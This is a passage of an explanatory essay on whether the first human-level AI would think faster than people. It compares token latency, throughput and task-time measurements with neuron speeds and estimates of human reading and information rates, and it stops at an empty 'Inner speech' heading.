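# Would the First Human-Level AI Think Faster Than People?

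## What "thinking faster" means and why the first system matters

Human-level AI here means an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a somewhat lower bar, the median person on most cognitive tasks. Much of the debate about human-level AI concerns when it will arrive, but its speed also matters. The first such system might take a minute, an hour, a day or a month to do a skilled person's day of work. That would affect how quickly AI could speed up research and whether people could follow and check what it does.

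Suppose a software engineer and an AI agent (a language model that can also run programs and use tools) are both asked at nine on Monday morning to find a bug in a large program, fix it and write a short description of the fix. The agent finishes at ten that morning and the engineer at five that afternoon. A colleague then needs most of a working day to check each fix. The company releases new versions at nine every morning, so the agent's fix is released on Tuesday and the engineer's on Wednesday.

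| What the clock measures | Engineer | AI agent | Speed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text produced | 45 words a minute | 4,500 words a minute | 100 |
| Task finished | 8 hours | 1 hour | 8 |
| Repair in use | 48 hours | 24 hours | 2 |

A speed multiple is human time divided by AI time for the same work. The multiple often depends on what is timed. To use invented figures, the same agent doing the same job could be a hundred times faster than a person by one measure, eight times faster by another and twice as fast by a third.

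### Tokens, copies and throughput

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens make about 75 English words. To produce a token, the hardware runs the input through every layer of the model, a process called a forward pass. Each pass ordinarily yields one new token, which is added to the input for the next pass. The passes must run one after another because each uses the token produced by the previous one.

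Token latency, the time from one token to the next, sets the serial speed, which is how fast one running copy of the model gets through steps that must happen in order. A latency of 10 milliseconds gives 100 tokens a second, or the 4,500 words a minute in the table. The agent still needs an hour, partly because most of what it writes never reaches the reader. Many models produce reasoning tokens, which are working text generated before the answer, and OpenAI charges for these as output although the user does not see them. If the agent writes 240,000 tokens while making its repair, that takes 40 minutes, and it spends the other 20 waiting for the program's tests to run.

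Providers rarely run a model for one user at a time. For every forward pass, the hardware must read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory, and one reading can serve a group of requests, called a batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the simplest case, a single chip handling short inputs. In that case, the token latency is the time needed to read the weights or the time needed to do the arithmetic, whichever is longer. Reading takes the same time for any batch size, while the arithmetic takes longer as requests are added. Until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, the provider can add requests without slowing anyone down. Throughput, the total output of all the copies per second, is the batch size divided by the token latency, so it rises with every request added up to that point.

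A hundred copies that each take 10 milliseconds per token have a combined throughput of 10,000 tokens a second. If each copy has its own repair job of 240,000 tokens, all hundred jobs are ready after 40 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for tests. One copy with a hundred times the serial speed would have the same throughput and also finish the hundred jobs in 40 minutes, but it would deliver the first after 24 seconds. The gap is widest when there is only one job. The fast copy finishes it in 24 seconds, while the hundred ordinary copies may need close to 40 minutes because most of them can do little until one has found out what is wrong.

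Some jobs are easy to divide. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand workers could share them out. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Genewein and colleagues draw the same distinction for computing power, which can speed up an AI's thinking through depth, meaning faster sequential computation, or through breadth, meaning more parallel computation. Only depth shortens a chain of steps that cannot be split.

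### Text, tasks and calendar time

The text multiple is the easiest to measure and the least informative, because a model can write quickly and still try many approaches that fail. The task multiple compares the total time taken to reach a finished result. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Faster coding also contributes. A good share of the task multiple therefore reflects skill and knowledge, so a model with modest serial speed could still have a high task multiple.

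METR's comparison also somewhat favours the machine. It leaves out the tasks the agents fail, which a human-level system would still have to master. The people METR timed were skilled professionals, but they had little background for each task, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. METR does not publish exact times for the agents, since these vary with the provider and the set-up.

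A better-known METR figure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It is often mistaken for a measure of the model's speed. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a very wide margin of error. The model therefore has even odds on a task that would take a person that long, and when it succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than the person would.

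Calendar time for a whole project includes everything the AI has to wait for. For example, a full METR evaluation takes about 1,000 agent runs, which could in theory finish in about a day. In practice, equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review suspicious results, so the process takes at least one to two weeks. Faster agents would shorten only the agent runs.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks made the physical version of this point against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that a very fast mind would see the outside world in slow motion. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) imagines leafing through a telephone directory with such a mind, and notes that the calculations would speed up but the hands turning the pages would not. Wilks is right that faster thinking doesn't shorten a whole task by the same factor. But his objection doesn't count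 against the claim that the thinking itself is fast, and a good deal of office and research work requires little physical action.

How much faster thinking would speed up a project is currently a matter of judgement. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare imaginary AI companies. The first has a fiftieth of a normal company's working time, a fifth of its staff and no researchers above the median, but the same total computing power. They guess that a normal company would match its progress in at most a tenth of the time. They argue that a company whose staff are fifty times as fast, fifty times as numerous and all world-class should gain at least as much speed as the first company loses. Their best guess is that it would make progress about 20 times as fast as a normal company. This estimate is an intuition, and it assumes that gains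 above today's level mirror losses below it.

Even the "50 times" in this example combines serial speed with other advantages: a factor of three because AI systems work around the clock, and some gain from better coordination. Dividing by three leaves about 17.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates speed from other ways a mind could surpass people. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

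In the terms used above, the first form is about serial speed and the second is about many copies. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 5*). In her example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds the fact ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

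Wilks objects that speed cannot be enough for superintelligence, since calculators have been very fast for decades and nobody thinks they are intelligent. But Bostrom's definition already requires a speed superintelligence to be able to do everything a human mind can do. A human-level AI meets that requirement by assumption, or nearly so, which leaves open whether it would also be much faster when it first arrives. Wilks also says that enough parallelism can always raise raw speed. This is true of his example, searching a large memory, but not of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

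Quality is harder to separate from speed. A better thinker needs fewer attempts, so it finishes sooner even if it produces tokens at the same rate, as METR's explanation for its agents suggests. A weaker model can sometimes compensate by writing more reasoning tokens, but this takes longer.

### Why the first system is a special case

The term "human-level" doesn't specify how much a system costs or how long it takes to do the work. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes AI that can reproduce what a person does "at any cost and speed" from AI that can replace a person at a person's price. Only the first kind could be very slow, because a very slow system could not compete with people for most jobs. AI Impacts notes that an early system might be much slower than a person and cost a few orders of magnitude more, but gives no probability for this. Grace (2015),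 in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, adds that the expensive kind could plausibly come years before the affordable one, and that people often imagine the two arriving together because they lack separate names for them.

An early system will probably be slower than its successors, because its developers will have put ability first, perhaps with a very large model or very long chains of reasoning, and will not yet have had time to make it efficient. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that in their own scenario, the first automated researchers may be fewer and slower if they need heavy computation for each answer, with both number and speed rising soon afterwards. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a system that starts out 64 times as expensive as a person would cost the same as a person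 after three years. A forecast for AI "at human level" can therefore be correct for systems three years after the first one but wrong for the first one itself.

In an older argument, the starting speed depends on whether hardware or software has been holding AI back. Sandberg (2010) describes it in *Why early singularities are softer*, which reports on a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI should appear on about the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas, so by the time they find them there is enough computing power for many copies, or for faster or bigger ones.

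This choice is less clear-cut for modern systems, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. A developer that strained its budget to train the first human-level AI would still own the machines it trained on, and could run many copies on them. Using those machines to make a single copy think faster is harder. Erdil finds that spreading one model over more chips shortens the token latency only up to a point, after which communication delays between chips outweigh the gain. The developer may well be able to run many copies of the first system before it can make any one of them fast.

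### Starting high and uneven skills

Two arguments collected by AI Impacts point towards a first system that is well beyond people in some respect. Both appear in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), which asks whether AI will bring sudden jumps, measured in years of earlier progress achieved at once. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means roughly human-level AI.)

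The "starting high" argument begins from the fact that a new kind of thing has to start somewhere on every scale that applies to it. The first aeroplane did not fly far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had built a series of smaller ones the size of insects and birds. The first human-level AI might similarly start high on a scale that matters.

AI Impacts replies that examples like wingspan come to mind because they are unimportant. People have usually already pursued an important ability by other means, so a jump in it should show up in a broader measure with a long record, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare in such records, and AI Impacts had verified around five.

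A different argument, "uneven skills", is that a machine needs every ability a task requires before it can replace a person, and those abilities improve at different rates. By the time the weakest is good enough, others will be far past the human level. For example, a self-driving car safe enough for all roads may be much better than any human driver at noticing bicycles. Genewein and colleagues expect the same of the first human-level AI because current models already exceed people in many respects.

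AI Impacts answers that if replacing one process with another caused large jumps, they would be common, because such replacements happen often, yet large jumps are uncommon. People also rarely wait for a full replacement. For example, drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will bring no leap in navigation.

AI Impacts does not examine speed as a case of either argument, although it is a natural candidate because electronic parts switch far faster than neurons, and it is easy to imagine a machine that was fast long before it was competent. AI Impacts mentions speed only once, as an exception to the point about navigation. It observes that if computers are fast but cannot drive safely, a human driver has no way to use their speed.

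The replies are aimed at the claim that AI will bring a sudden jump, but a first human-level AI could be very fast without one if the slightly weaker models before it were also fast. METR's results suggest that these models are fast on the work they can do. The time that a particular kind of task takes can still change abruptly. A person sets the pace as long as they have to do the hard part, and that limit disappears once a machine can do the whole task. METR expects the time horizons of AI systems to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so these changes would come at different dates, many of them before any system reached human level overall.

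## Arguments from physics: neurons and transistors

The simplest argument that a human-level AI would think quickly is that transistors are much faster than neurons. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and even a busy neuron fires only a few hundred of them a second. The transistors in a chip switch on and off billions of times a second. People in this debate agree that the gap is enormous but disagree about how much of it would carry over to the speed of thought.

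### How fast the parts are

*Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives the length of a spike as about two milliseconds and collects estimates of how often neurons fire. Some researchers have assumed an average of five spikes a second, while an estimate based on the brain's energy supply gives only 0.16 a second for the primate neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Certain neurons fire 500 times a second or more. A neuron that fires only once every few seconds can still pass on a signal within milliseconds of receiving it, so the delay from one cell to the next is a better guide to the brain's serial speed than the average firing rate.

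Part of that delay is the time a signal takes to cross the synapse, the junction between two neurons. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* puts this at less than half a millisecond for fast connections. *Structural and functional specializations of human fast-spiking neurons support fast cortical signaling* gives the delay at each stage for one fast type of human neuron. In measurements, the second cell begins to respond 1.31 milliseconds after the first one fires. In computer models of the cell, the response takes another 0.85 milliseconds to reach the cell body, and starting a new spike takes about 0.6 more. The total is about 2.8 milliseconds per step, or some 360 steps a second.

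Signals also take time to travel, at up to 120 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres but much more slowly in most. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, stimulated the brains of 17 patients through implanted electrodes and combined the timings with scans of the wiring. In the four large bundles of fibres they examined, most connections were slow and fast ones were rare. *Efficient communication dynamics on macro-connectome, and the propagation speed* estimates a typical speed across the whole brain of 1 to 1.5 metres a second. The thin, uninsulated fibres within the cortex are slower still, and *Decodable Spectral Structure of Input Noise in a Layered Cortical Spiking Network* models them at 0.3 metres a second.

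A chip's clock rate is the number of times per second that the signal keeping its parts in step ticks. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, gives a rate of about a billion ticks per second, or 1 gigahertz, for chips that run AI models. General-purpose processors have somewhat higher clock rates. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML* lists an IBM processor sold in 2012 with a base rate of 5.5 gigahertz, and an overclocked chip in liquid nitrogen that reached 8.79 gigahertz the same year. By then, clock rates had been rising slowly for some time, and most performance gains came from other design changes. Between chips, signals travel through ordinary glass fibre at about two thirds of the speed of light.

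| | Brain | Electronics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic steps a second | about 360 | 1 to 5 billion | 3 to 14 million |
| Signal speed, fastest paths | 120 m/s | 200 to 300 million m/s | about 2 million |
| Signal speed, typical paths | 1 to 1.5 m/s | 200 to 300 million m/s | 130 to 300 million |

Bostrom's version of the comparison is the best known. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a 2-gigahertz processor, whose clock rate is ten million times higher. He also calculates how signal speed limits the size of a mind. If a signal must make a round trip between any two parts within 10 milliseconds, a brain with the fastest nerve fibres can be only about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be as big as a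 dwarf planet.

In that passage, Bostrom treats fast components as one of several hardware advantages. He sees their main benefit as letting a machine add rapid step-by-step processing to the parallel pattern-matching that brains already do well. He doesn't conclude that a digital mind would think ten million times as fast as a person.

### The 10,000-times calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and calculate a speed for thought itself. The calculation appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns against building superhuman AI. They start with a transistor that switches a billion times a second and allow 1,000 successive switches to do the work of one neural spike. The hardware can then do the work of a million successive spikes each second. A neuron can fire a hundred times a second,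 so the machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

A hundred spikes a second is too low for the fastest neurons. At 500 spikes a second, the multiple falls to 2,000, and at the 360 steps a second calculated above, it is about 2,800. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the allowance of 1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend that allowance with an extreme case. Suppose a thousand interactions affect a spike's strength as it travels, and each result depends on the one before. Representing that strength might take hundreds of transistors, which would have to change state 1,000 times in series. Even then the machine would be 10,000 times faster.

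The calculation counts only the switches that have to happen one after another. Imitating a neuron might take millions of switches in all, but that wouldn't change the result if most of them happened at once. For example, a circuit can add a thousand inputs in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 999 additions but only ten rounds. Each addition is itself a short chain of switches, so the whole sum should take well under 1,000 switches in sequence.

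Yudkowsky and Soares say they mean to show how quickly the abstract work of human-style thinking could be done in principle, not to predict how many transistor operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. They use existing transistors as a lower bound on one aspect of what is physically possible. Their 1,000 operations cover only the information that a spike carries, not the processing that determines whether a neuron fires. They know of no scientific consensus on that processing, but they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain of switches for it were much longer than a thousand.

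They also describe a kind of machine that would reach such speeds. In its crudest form, one set of transistors records which neurons are firing, and fixed circuits work out which will fire next. They concede that this version probably couldn't do what a brain does, because real spikes are not simply on or off, and that it couldn't learn, because its rules are wired in. Any version would need enough circuits to update every neuron at once. The calculation assumes that this hardware is available, and the way brains work suggests that a great deal of it would be necessary.

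### The hundred-step argument

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to argue about how the brain must be organised. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) restates their reasoning. People can name a picture, or judge whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for each basic step, so either task can take only about a hundred steps in a row. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for such tasks, and were much less general. The brain must therefore do a lot in each step by using huge numbers of neurons at once.

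Electronics could easily speed up a chain of a hundred steps. If a machine could carry out each step in 1,000 ticks of a 1-gigahertz clock, the half-second judgement would take a tenth of a millisecond, which is 5,000 times faster.

Each of those steps, however, involves many neurons working in parallel. Feldman and colleagues put the number of neurons at about a hundred billion. With roughly a thousand connections each, the machine would have a hundred trillion connections to process at each step. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has a little over half a million multiplying circuits, according to an estimate by an engineer who commented on Erdil's post. If these circuits split up the connections and processed them in turn, each would handle nearly 200 million per step, which would take about a tenth of a second. The hundred steps would take ten seconds, 20 times as long as the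 person needs.

This count is crude. It overstates the chip's work because most neurons are silent at any given moment, so much of the computation could be skipped. It also ignores the time needed to fetch data from memory, which makes the chip look faster than it is. But it shows how a machine with far faster parts can end up slower than a brain, because it does one after another the operations that the brain does at the same time.

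Feldman and colleagues accepted that electronic parts switch a million times faster than neurons, but thought the number of connections was a much more serious limit for artificial systems. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, while a component in a conventional 1980s chip rarely fed as many as six.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn rejected the inference from the speed of neurons to the speed of thought. They held that thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as in a conventional computer program, and some of their opponents cited the hundred-step limit against this view. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the limit "excludes nothing", because the absolute speed of a process depends on how it is physically built. No one can predict how fast a mental procedure will run from the firing time of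 a neuron without a theory of how neurons carry out its operations. No such theory existed, and they thought it uncertain whether firing was even the relevant event in learning and memory, since chemical processes in neurons run on many different timescales.

That verdict goes too far. The half second is a measured time, and a signal can't pass from neuron to neuron many more than one or two hundred times within it. But Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that nobody knows how much thinking happens in each pass. So when we compare spikes with clock ticks, we have no unit of useful work for the brain.

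### Erdil's objection to clock speeds

Erdil makes the corresponding point about chips. A tick lasts about a nanosecond, which is too short for a chip to do anything useful. On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, data takes about 30 ticks to arrive from the nearest on-chip memory and 200 to 350 from the next level. Because of these and other delays, any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds, or 140,000 ticks. A language model performs a couple of hundred of these in a row for each token, so Erdil estimated a limit of about 50 tokens a second.

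These times greatly change the result of Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation. Suppose one matrix multiplication does the work of one round of spikes. The A100 can perform about 220,000 of the smallest multiplications in sequence each second, or 10,000 of the efficient ones. These rates are 2,200 and 100 times faster than a hundred spikes a second. Either would still be a remarkable speed for a mind, but one such multiplication covers only a tiny fraction of the connections in a brain.

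In the discussion under his post, Erdil gives another reason to distrust the ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed. Computers are at least ten orders of magnitude faster than people at multiplying 32-bit numbers. He estimates that they are only about 20 times faster at producing text, assuming that a quick typist writes one word a second and a language model writes 20. Computers do both tasks with similar transistors, so transistor speed alone can't predict their advantage at another task, such as research.

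Erdil prefers to compare total arithmetic. He puts the brain's computing power at the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, similar to an H100's, although the brain uses 20 watts and the chip 700. The leading language models of early 2024 needed between 10<sup>11</sup> and 10<sup>12</sup> operations for each forward pass, so that much computing power could run one of them at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

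But this compares throughput, not serial speed. If the model needs 200 multiplications in a row for each token, and each takes neurons 2.8 milliseconds, a single copy running on brain-like hardware would produce one token about every half second. It could reach Erdil's figure only by working on thousands of separate texts at once. His estimate is good evidence that brains do a great deal of computation, but it doesn't rule out that electronics could complete a chain of steps much faster.

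Erdil says in the discussion that he thinks AIs can think faster than people, but not seven orders of magnitude faster, and that the quality of thinking has to count as well as its speed.

### Spikes, heat and dedicated circuits

One commenter on the post replied that a spike isn't a unit of thought either. Neurons fire on a scale of 10 milliseconds to a second, and little useful thinking happens between spikes. Erdil replied that this was a reason to abandon the comparison. The ratio would still be informative if brains and chips needed similar numbers of basic steps to do a piece of useful work, but the available figures suggest they don't. A quick human judgement, such as naming a picture, takes about a hundred neural steps, while an A100 running at 50 tokens a second takes about 28 million clock ticks per token. Naming a picture may involve more thought than producing a token, but hardly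 hundreds of thousands of times more.

The same commenter also objected to counting the brain's operations. A chip's operations per second are available to its user, whereas the brain's are an estimate of its internal activity, and a process with fewer operations might produce the same results. Erdil accepted that software could become more efficient, but thought current computing requirements were still worth comparing.

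Another defence of the component argument relies on heat. Engineers can often make a chip faster by supplying more power, until it overheats. The commenter estimates that a high-end chip, assuming it is a millimetre thick, gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, 100,000 times as much as the brain, which gives off about a hundredth of a watt in the same volume. On this view, the brain runs far below the speed physics allows, and a machine that could carry out the same computation could do so much faster.

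This is a fair argument about a thin chip, which loses its heat through its surface, but it is harder to apply to a whole mind. A brain-sized block with the same power density would give off about a megawatt, and no ordinary cooling system could remove that much heat from such a small space. Spreading the chips out solves the heat problem but makes signals travel further. AI chips also use much of the extra power to run many multipliers in parallel rather than to finish each step sooner.

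The engineer who estimated the H100's multipliers proposed the most concrete design. Today's chips reuse the same circuits for different parts of a model. In his design, every weight would have its own multiplier, as every synapse in the brain has its own physical connection. A model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. He estimates that it could run one to two million times faster than the brain, whose "clock" he puts at one or two thousand steps a second.

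He checks the estimate against a human reaction that takes 300 milliseconds. After subtracting the time signals spend in the nerves, he estimates that about 187 layers of neurons could act in sequence. A machine a million times faster would have 300 nanoseconds for the same reaction. Light in a hollow fibre covers a metre in about 3 nanoseconds, so nearly all of that time is left for computation. At ten clock ticks per layer, the machine would need a clock of about 6.25 gigahertz. That is slightly above the fastest production processor mentioned earlier and below the record set in liquid nitrogen, so a millionfold speed-up would need a clock speed close to the highest that silicon has reached.

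Erdil answered that distance would limit the machine's speed. A design on the scale of the brain might need 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers, which would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a clock synchronising the whole area could tick only about 300,000 times a second. A real machine would be slower still, because later layers have to wait for earlier ones. The engineer replied that nobody would build it as one enormous chip. Instead, about 10,000 separate chips, connected by optical links, could each run on their own fast clock, with each group of chips handling one layer.

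Separate clocks do keep every chip busy, but Erdil is right that a token still has to wait while signals travel between chips. Even his 300,000 ticks a second would be 300 times the engineer's lower figure for the brain. How much the delay matters depends on the size of the model. The silicon for the 175-billion-weight model would fit in a square about 18 metres across, which light crosses in 60 nanoseconds, so a hundred crossings per token would add only 6 microseconds. For a model of that size, distance would be a much greater obstacle to a millionfold advantage than to a thousandfold one.

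Cost is the more immediate obstacle. The engineer himself doesn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because running many slower copies on the same silicon and electricity would earn far more. One copy of a 175-billion-weight model would need as much silicon as 310,000 leading AI chips, and he thinks a human-level AI would probably need many more weights.

### Unused ways to cut the delay

Many improvements on today's hardware would be cheaper than a machine with a circuit for every weight. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, lists ten that the large language models (LLMs) of 2025 had barely used. It starts from a demonstration in which a model on specialised hardware finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds, at 1,500 tokens a second.

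Some of Gwern's suggestions would reduce the number of tokens a model has to generate in sequence. Developers could design programming languages that need fewer tokens and train models to reason more tersely. They could also train models to do some of their reasoning in internal numerical form, which might compress a long chain of text into a few forward passes. A model could also run several short attempts in parallel and keep the best, or prepare answers to a user's likely replies while waiting for the user to respond.

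Other suggestions would speed up each forward pass. A model can stop early on easy tokens, and developers can store its weights less precisely, remove parts that contribute little, merge several layers into one wide layer, or train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Developers could also change the hardware by raising clock rates with stronger cooling, designing chips for a single kind of model, building one model's weights into a chip's circuits, or replacing electronic components with optical ones. The most extreme proposal is to retrain the model as a single network of logic gates with no separate layers.

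With all the suggestions combined, Gwern wouldn't be surprised if the 1.5-second task took about 10 milliseconds, a further 150-fold speedup. This is a guess, and the gains would probably overlap. For example, removing unimportant parts of a model leaves less for distillation to save. Gwern also imagines chips running at 100 gigahertz, more than ten times the liquid-nitrogen record. Some large improvement is better supported than a 150-fold one, because many of the suggestions are independent and several need no new physics.

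Gwern argues more broadly that no law of nature limits a human-level AI to the speed of human thought. The evidence from components supports this well. Even after Erdil's corrections, physics allows a mind hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person's, and perhaps much faster still with purpose-built hardware.

The first human-level AI is unlikely to have that hardware, because nobody can build a model's weights into a chip before the model exists, and making a chip takes months. Distillation also needs a finished model to imitate. The first system will probably run on general AI chips. It may also be slower because it is more capable, since Erdil notes that better models have tended to take longer over each token, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5. The figures for neurons and transistors therefore set a very high limit on how fast a human-level AI could eventually become, but they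 are equally compatible with a first system that thinks more slowly than a person.

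## Measurements of how fast people think

One way to compare the speed of human thought with a language model's is to time people at tasks with a countable output. Comparing neurons with transistors doesn't give a speed of thought, because nobody knows how much thinking a spike represents. Words are the most convenient unit of output. At 0.75 words per token, dividing words per minute by 45 (60 × 0.75) gives tokens per second.

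### Speaking, typing and reading

People talk at about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives a rate of 140 to 180 words a minute for audiobook narrators. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites a recommended rate of 160 words a minute for instructional presentations in English.

Typing is slower. The New York Times (2024) gives an average of 51 words a minute, or 1.1 tokens a second, and only a small fraction of people reach 120 words a minute. Composing a text takes much longer than typing it. Someone who finishes 2,000 words of a report in an eight-hour day averages about four words a minute, less than a tenth of a token per second. The writer spends most of that day reading, thinking and revising, so the number of finished words is a poor measure of how fast they think.

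The best data are on silent reading. Brysbaert combined 190 studies from 1901 to 2019, in which 18,573 healthy adults read ordinary text for comprehension or pleasure. Brysbaert excluded proofreading tests and tests that showed one word at a time. The average was 238 words a minute (5.3 tokens a second) for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which has shorter words. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Psychologists had long quoted 300 as the normal rate, partly based on small samples of good readers. The non-fiction average may be slightly high for the general population, because most participants were university students. In a study that tested both groups, students averaged 248 words a minute and other adults 218.

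The eyes account for part of this limit. A reader takes in about seven letters at each stop of the eyes and makes four or five stops a second, or roughly 280 words a minute. Experimenters can remove the need for eye movements by flashing words one after another in the same place. *Does reading speed matter?* reports that the fastest reading with comprehension they have confirmed this way is no more than 800 words a minute, or 18 tokens a second. Listening requires no eye movements either, yet *A Lingering Question Addressed* cites studies in which comprehension stayed high only up to about 275 words a minute. Most people probably can't understand language much faster than they already read.

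### Reaction times

Reaction times measure how long a person takes to begin responding. Zheng and Meister describe a 1952 experiment by the psychologist W. E. Hick, in which one of two to ten lamps lit up and people pressed the matching key. They took a few hundred milliseconds, and each doubling of the number of lamps added about the same delay. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and each doubling adds another bit. In later experiments of this kind, people handled about 5 bits a second, so each extra bit took about a fifth of a second.

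Some responses are faster. *Artificial Stupidity* states that the brain takes up to 100 milliseconds to process a complex image, and *Ultra Instinct*, an essay on fast-reacting AI, estimates that people decide where to look and how to move about ten times a second. A model that writes 100 tokens a second but takes half a second to produce the first one would react more slowly than a person. It could still finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner, because the initial delay would be a small part of the total time.

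### The estimate of 10 bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate from measurements of many activities that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. They choose tasks with a clear standard of success, work out how much information a correct performance contains, and divide by the time it takes. They ignore variations that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

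A fast typist copying 120 words a minute types about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit of information, so the typist is processing about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when copying random characters.

To check that finger speed isn't what limits the measured rate, Zheng and Meister look at contests in which people first take in information and reproduce it later. A competitor who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise which of about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements it is in, which is 65 bits of information.

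| Task | Information | Time | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying English text | 600 bits | 1 minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

The memory and puzzle results come from champions, so ordinary people would score lower. Other activities give higher figures, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure of about 10 bits a second is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a precise limit.

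The senses take in information far faster than people act on it. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of one light-sensitive cone cell in the eye at about 270 bits a second. The 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour. Much of the gap arises because the senses process many signals in parallel, while people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one. The brain seems to have enough neurons to run many such processes at once, and Zheng and Meister know of no convincing explanation for why it doesn't.

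For text, comparing speeds in bits gives the same ratio as comparing them in words. At five characters a word and one bit a character, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 375 bits a second, which is 37.5 times the fast typist's rate in both bits and words. *Ultra Instinct* equates 10 bits a second with one token a second, which assumes a vocabulary of 1,024 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English is more predictable, so 10 bits a second is about 2.7 tokens a second.

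### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to apply only to deliberate thought. They argue that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the nervous system's neurons and carries most of a person's information, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Sauerbrei told The New York Times that counting this unconscious control would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but accepted the estimate for conscious tasks. The objection would matter a great deal for a comparison with robots, but it matters much less for intellectual work, which is mostly deliberate.

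Researchers also disagree about whether the rate is constant. Hick's result suggested that people process information at the same rate however hard the task is, but *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, which measured people following a moving target, found that the rate rose with difficulty. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied the uncertainty of what people saw and how long they saw it. They estimated from the accuracy of the answers that cognitive control, the process that selects what to attend to, handles only 3 to 4 bits a second.

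The estimate covers only choices that show up in behaviour, which is a more serious problem for comparisons with AI. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that people might have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, and that its size "remains an empirical question". Hard thinking can also produce very little output. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 32 moves has made a 5-bit choice, at less than a hundredth of a bit per second. That rate is about a thousand times lower than a typist's, but it doesn't mean the player was thinking a thousand times more slowly.

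### Inner speech

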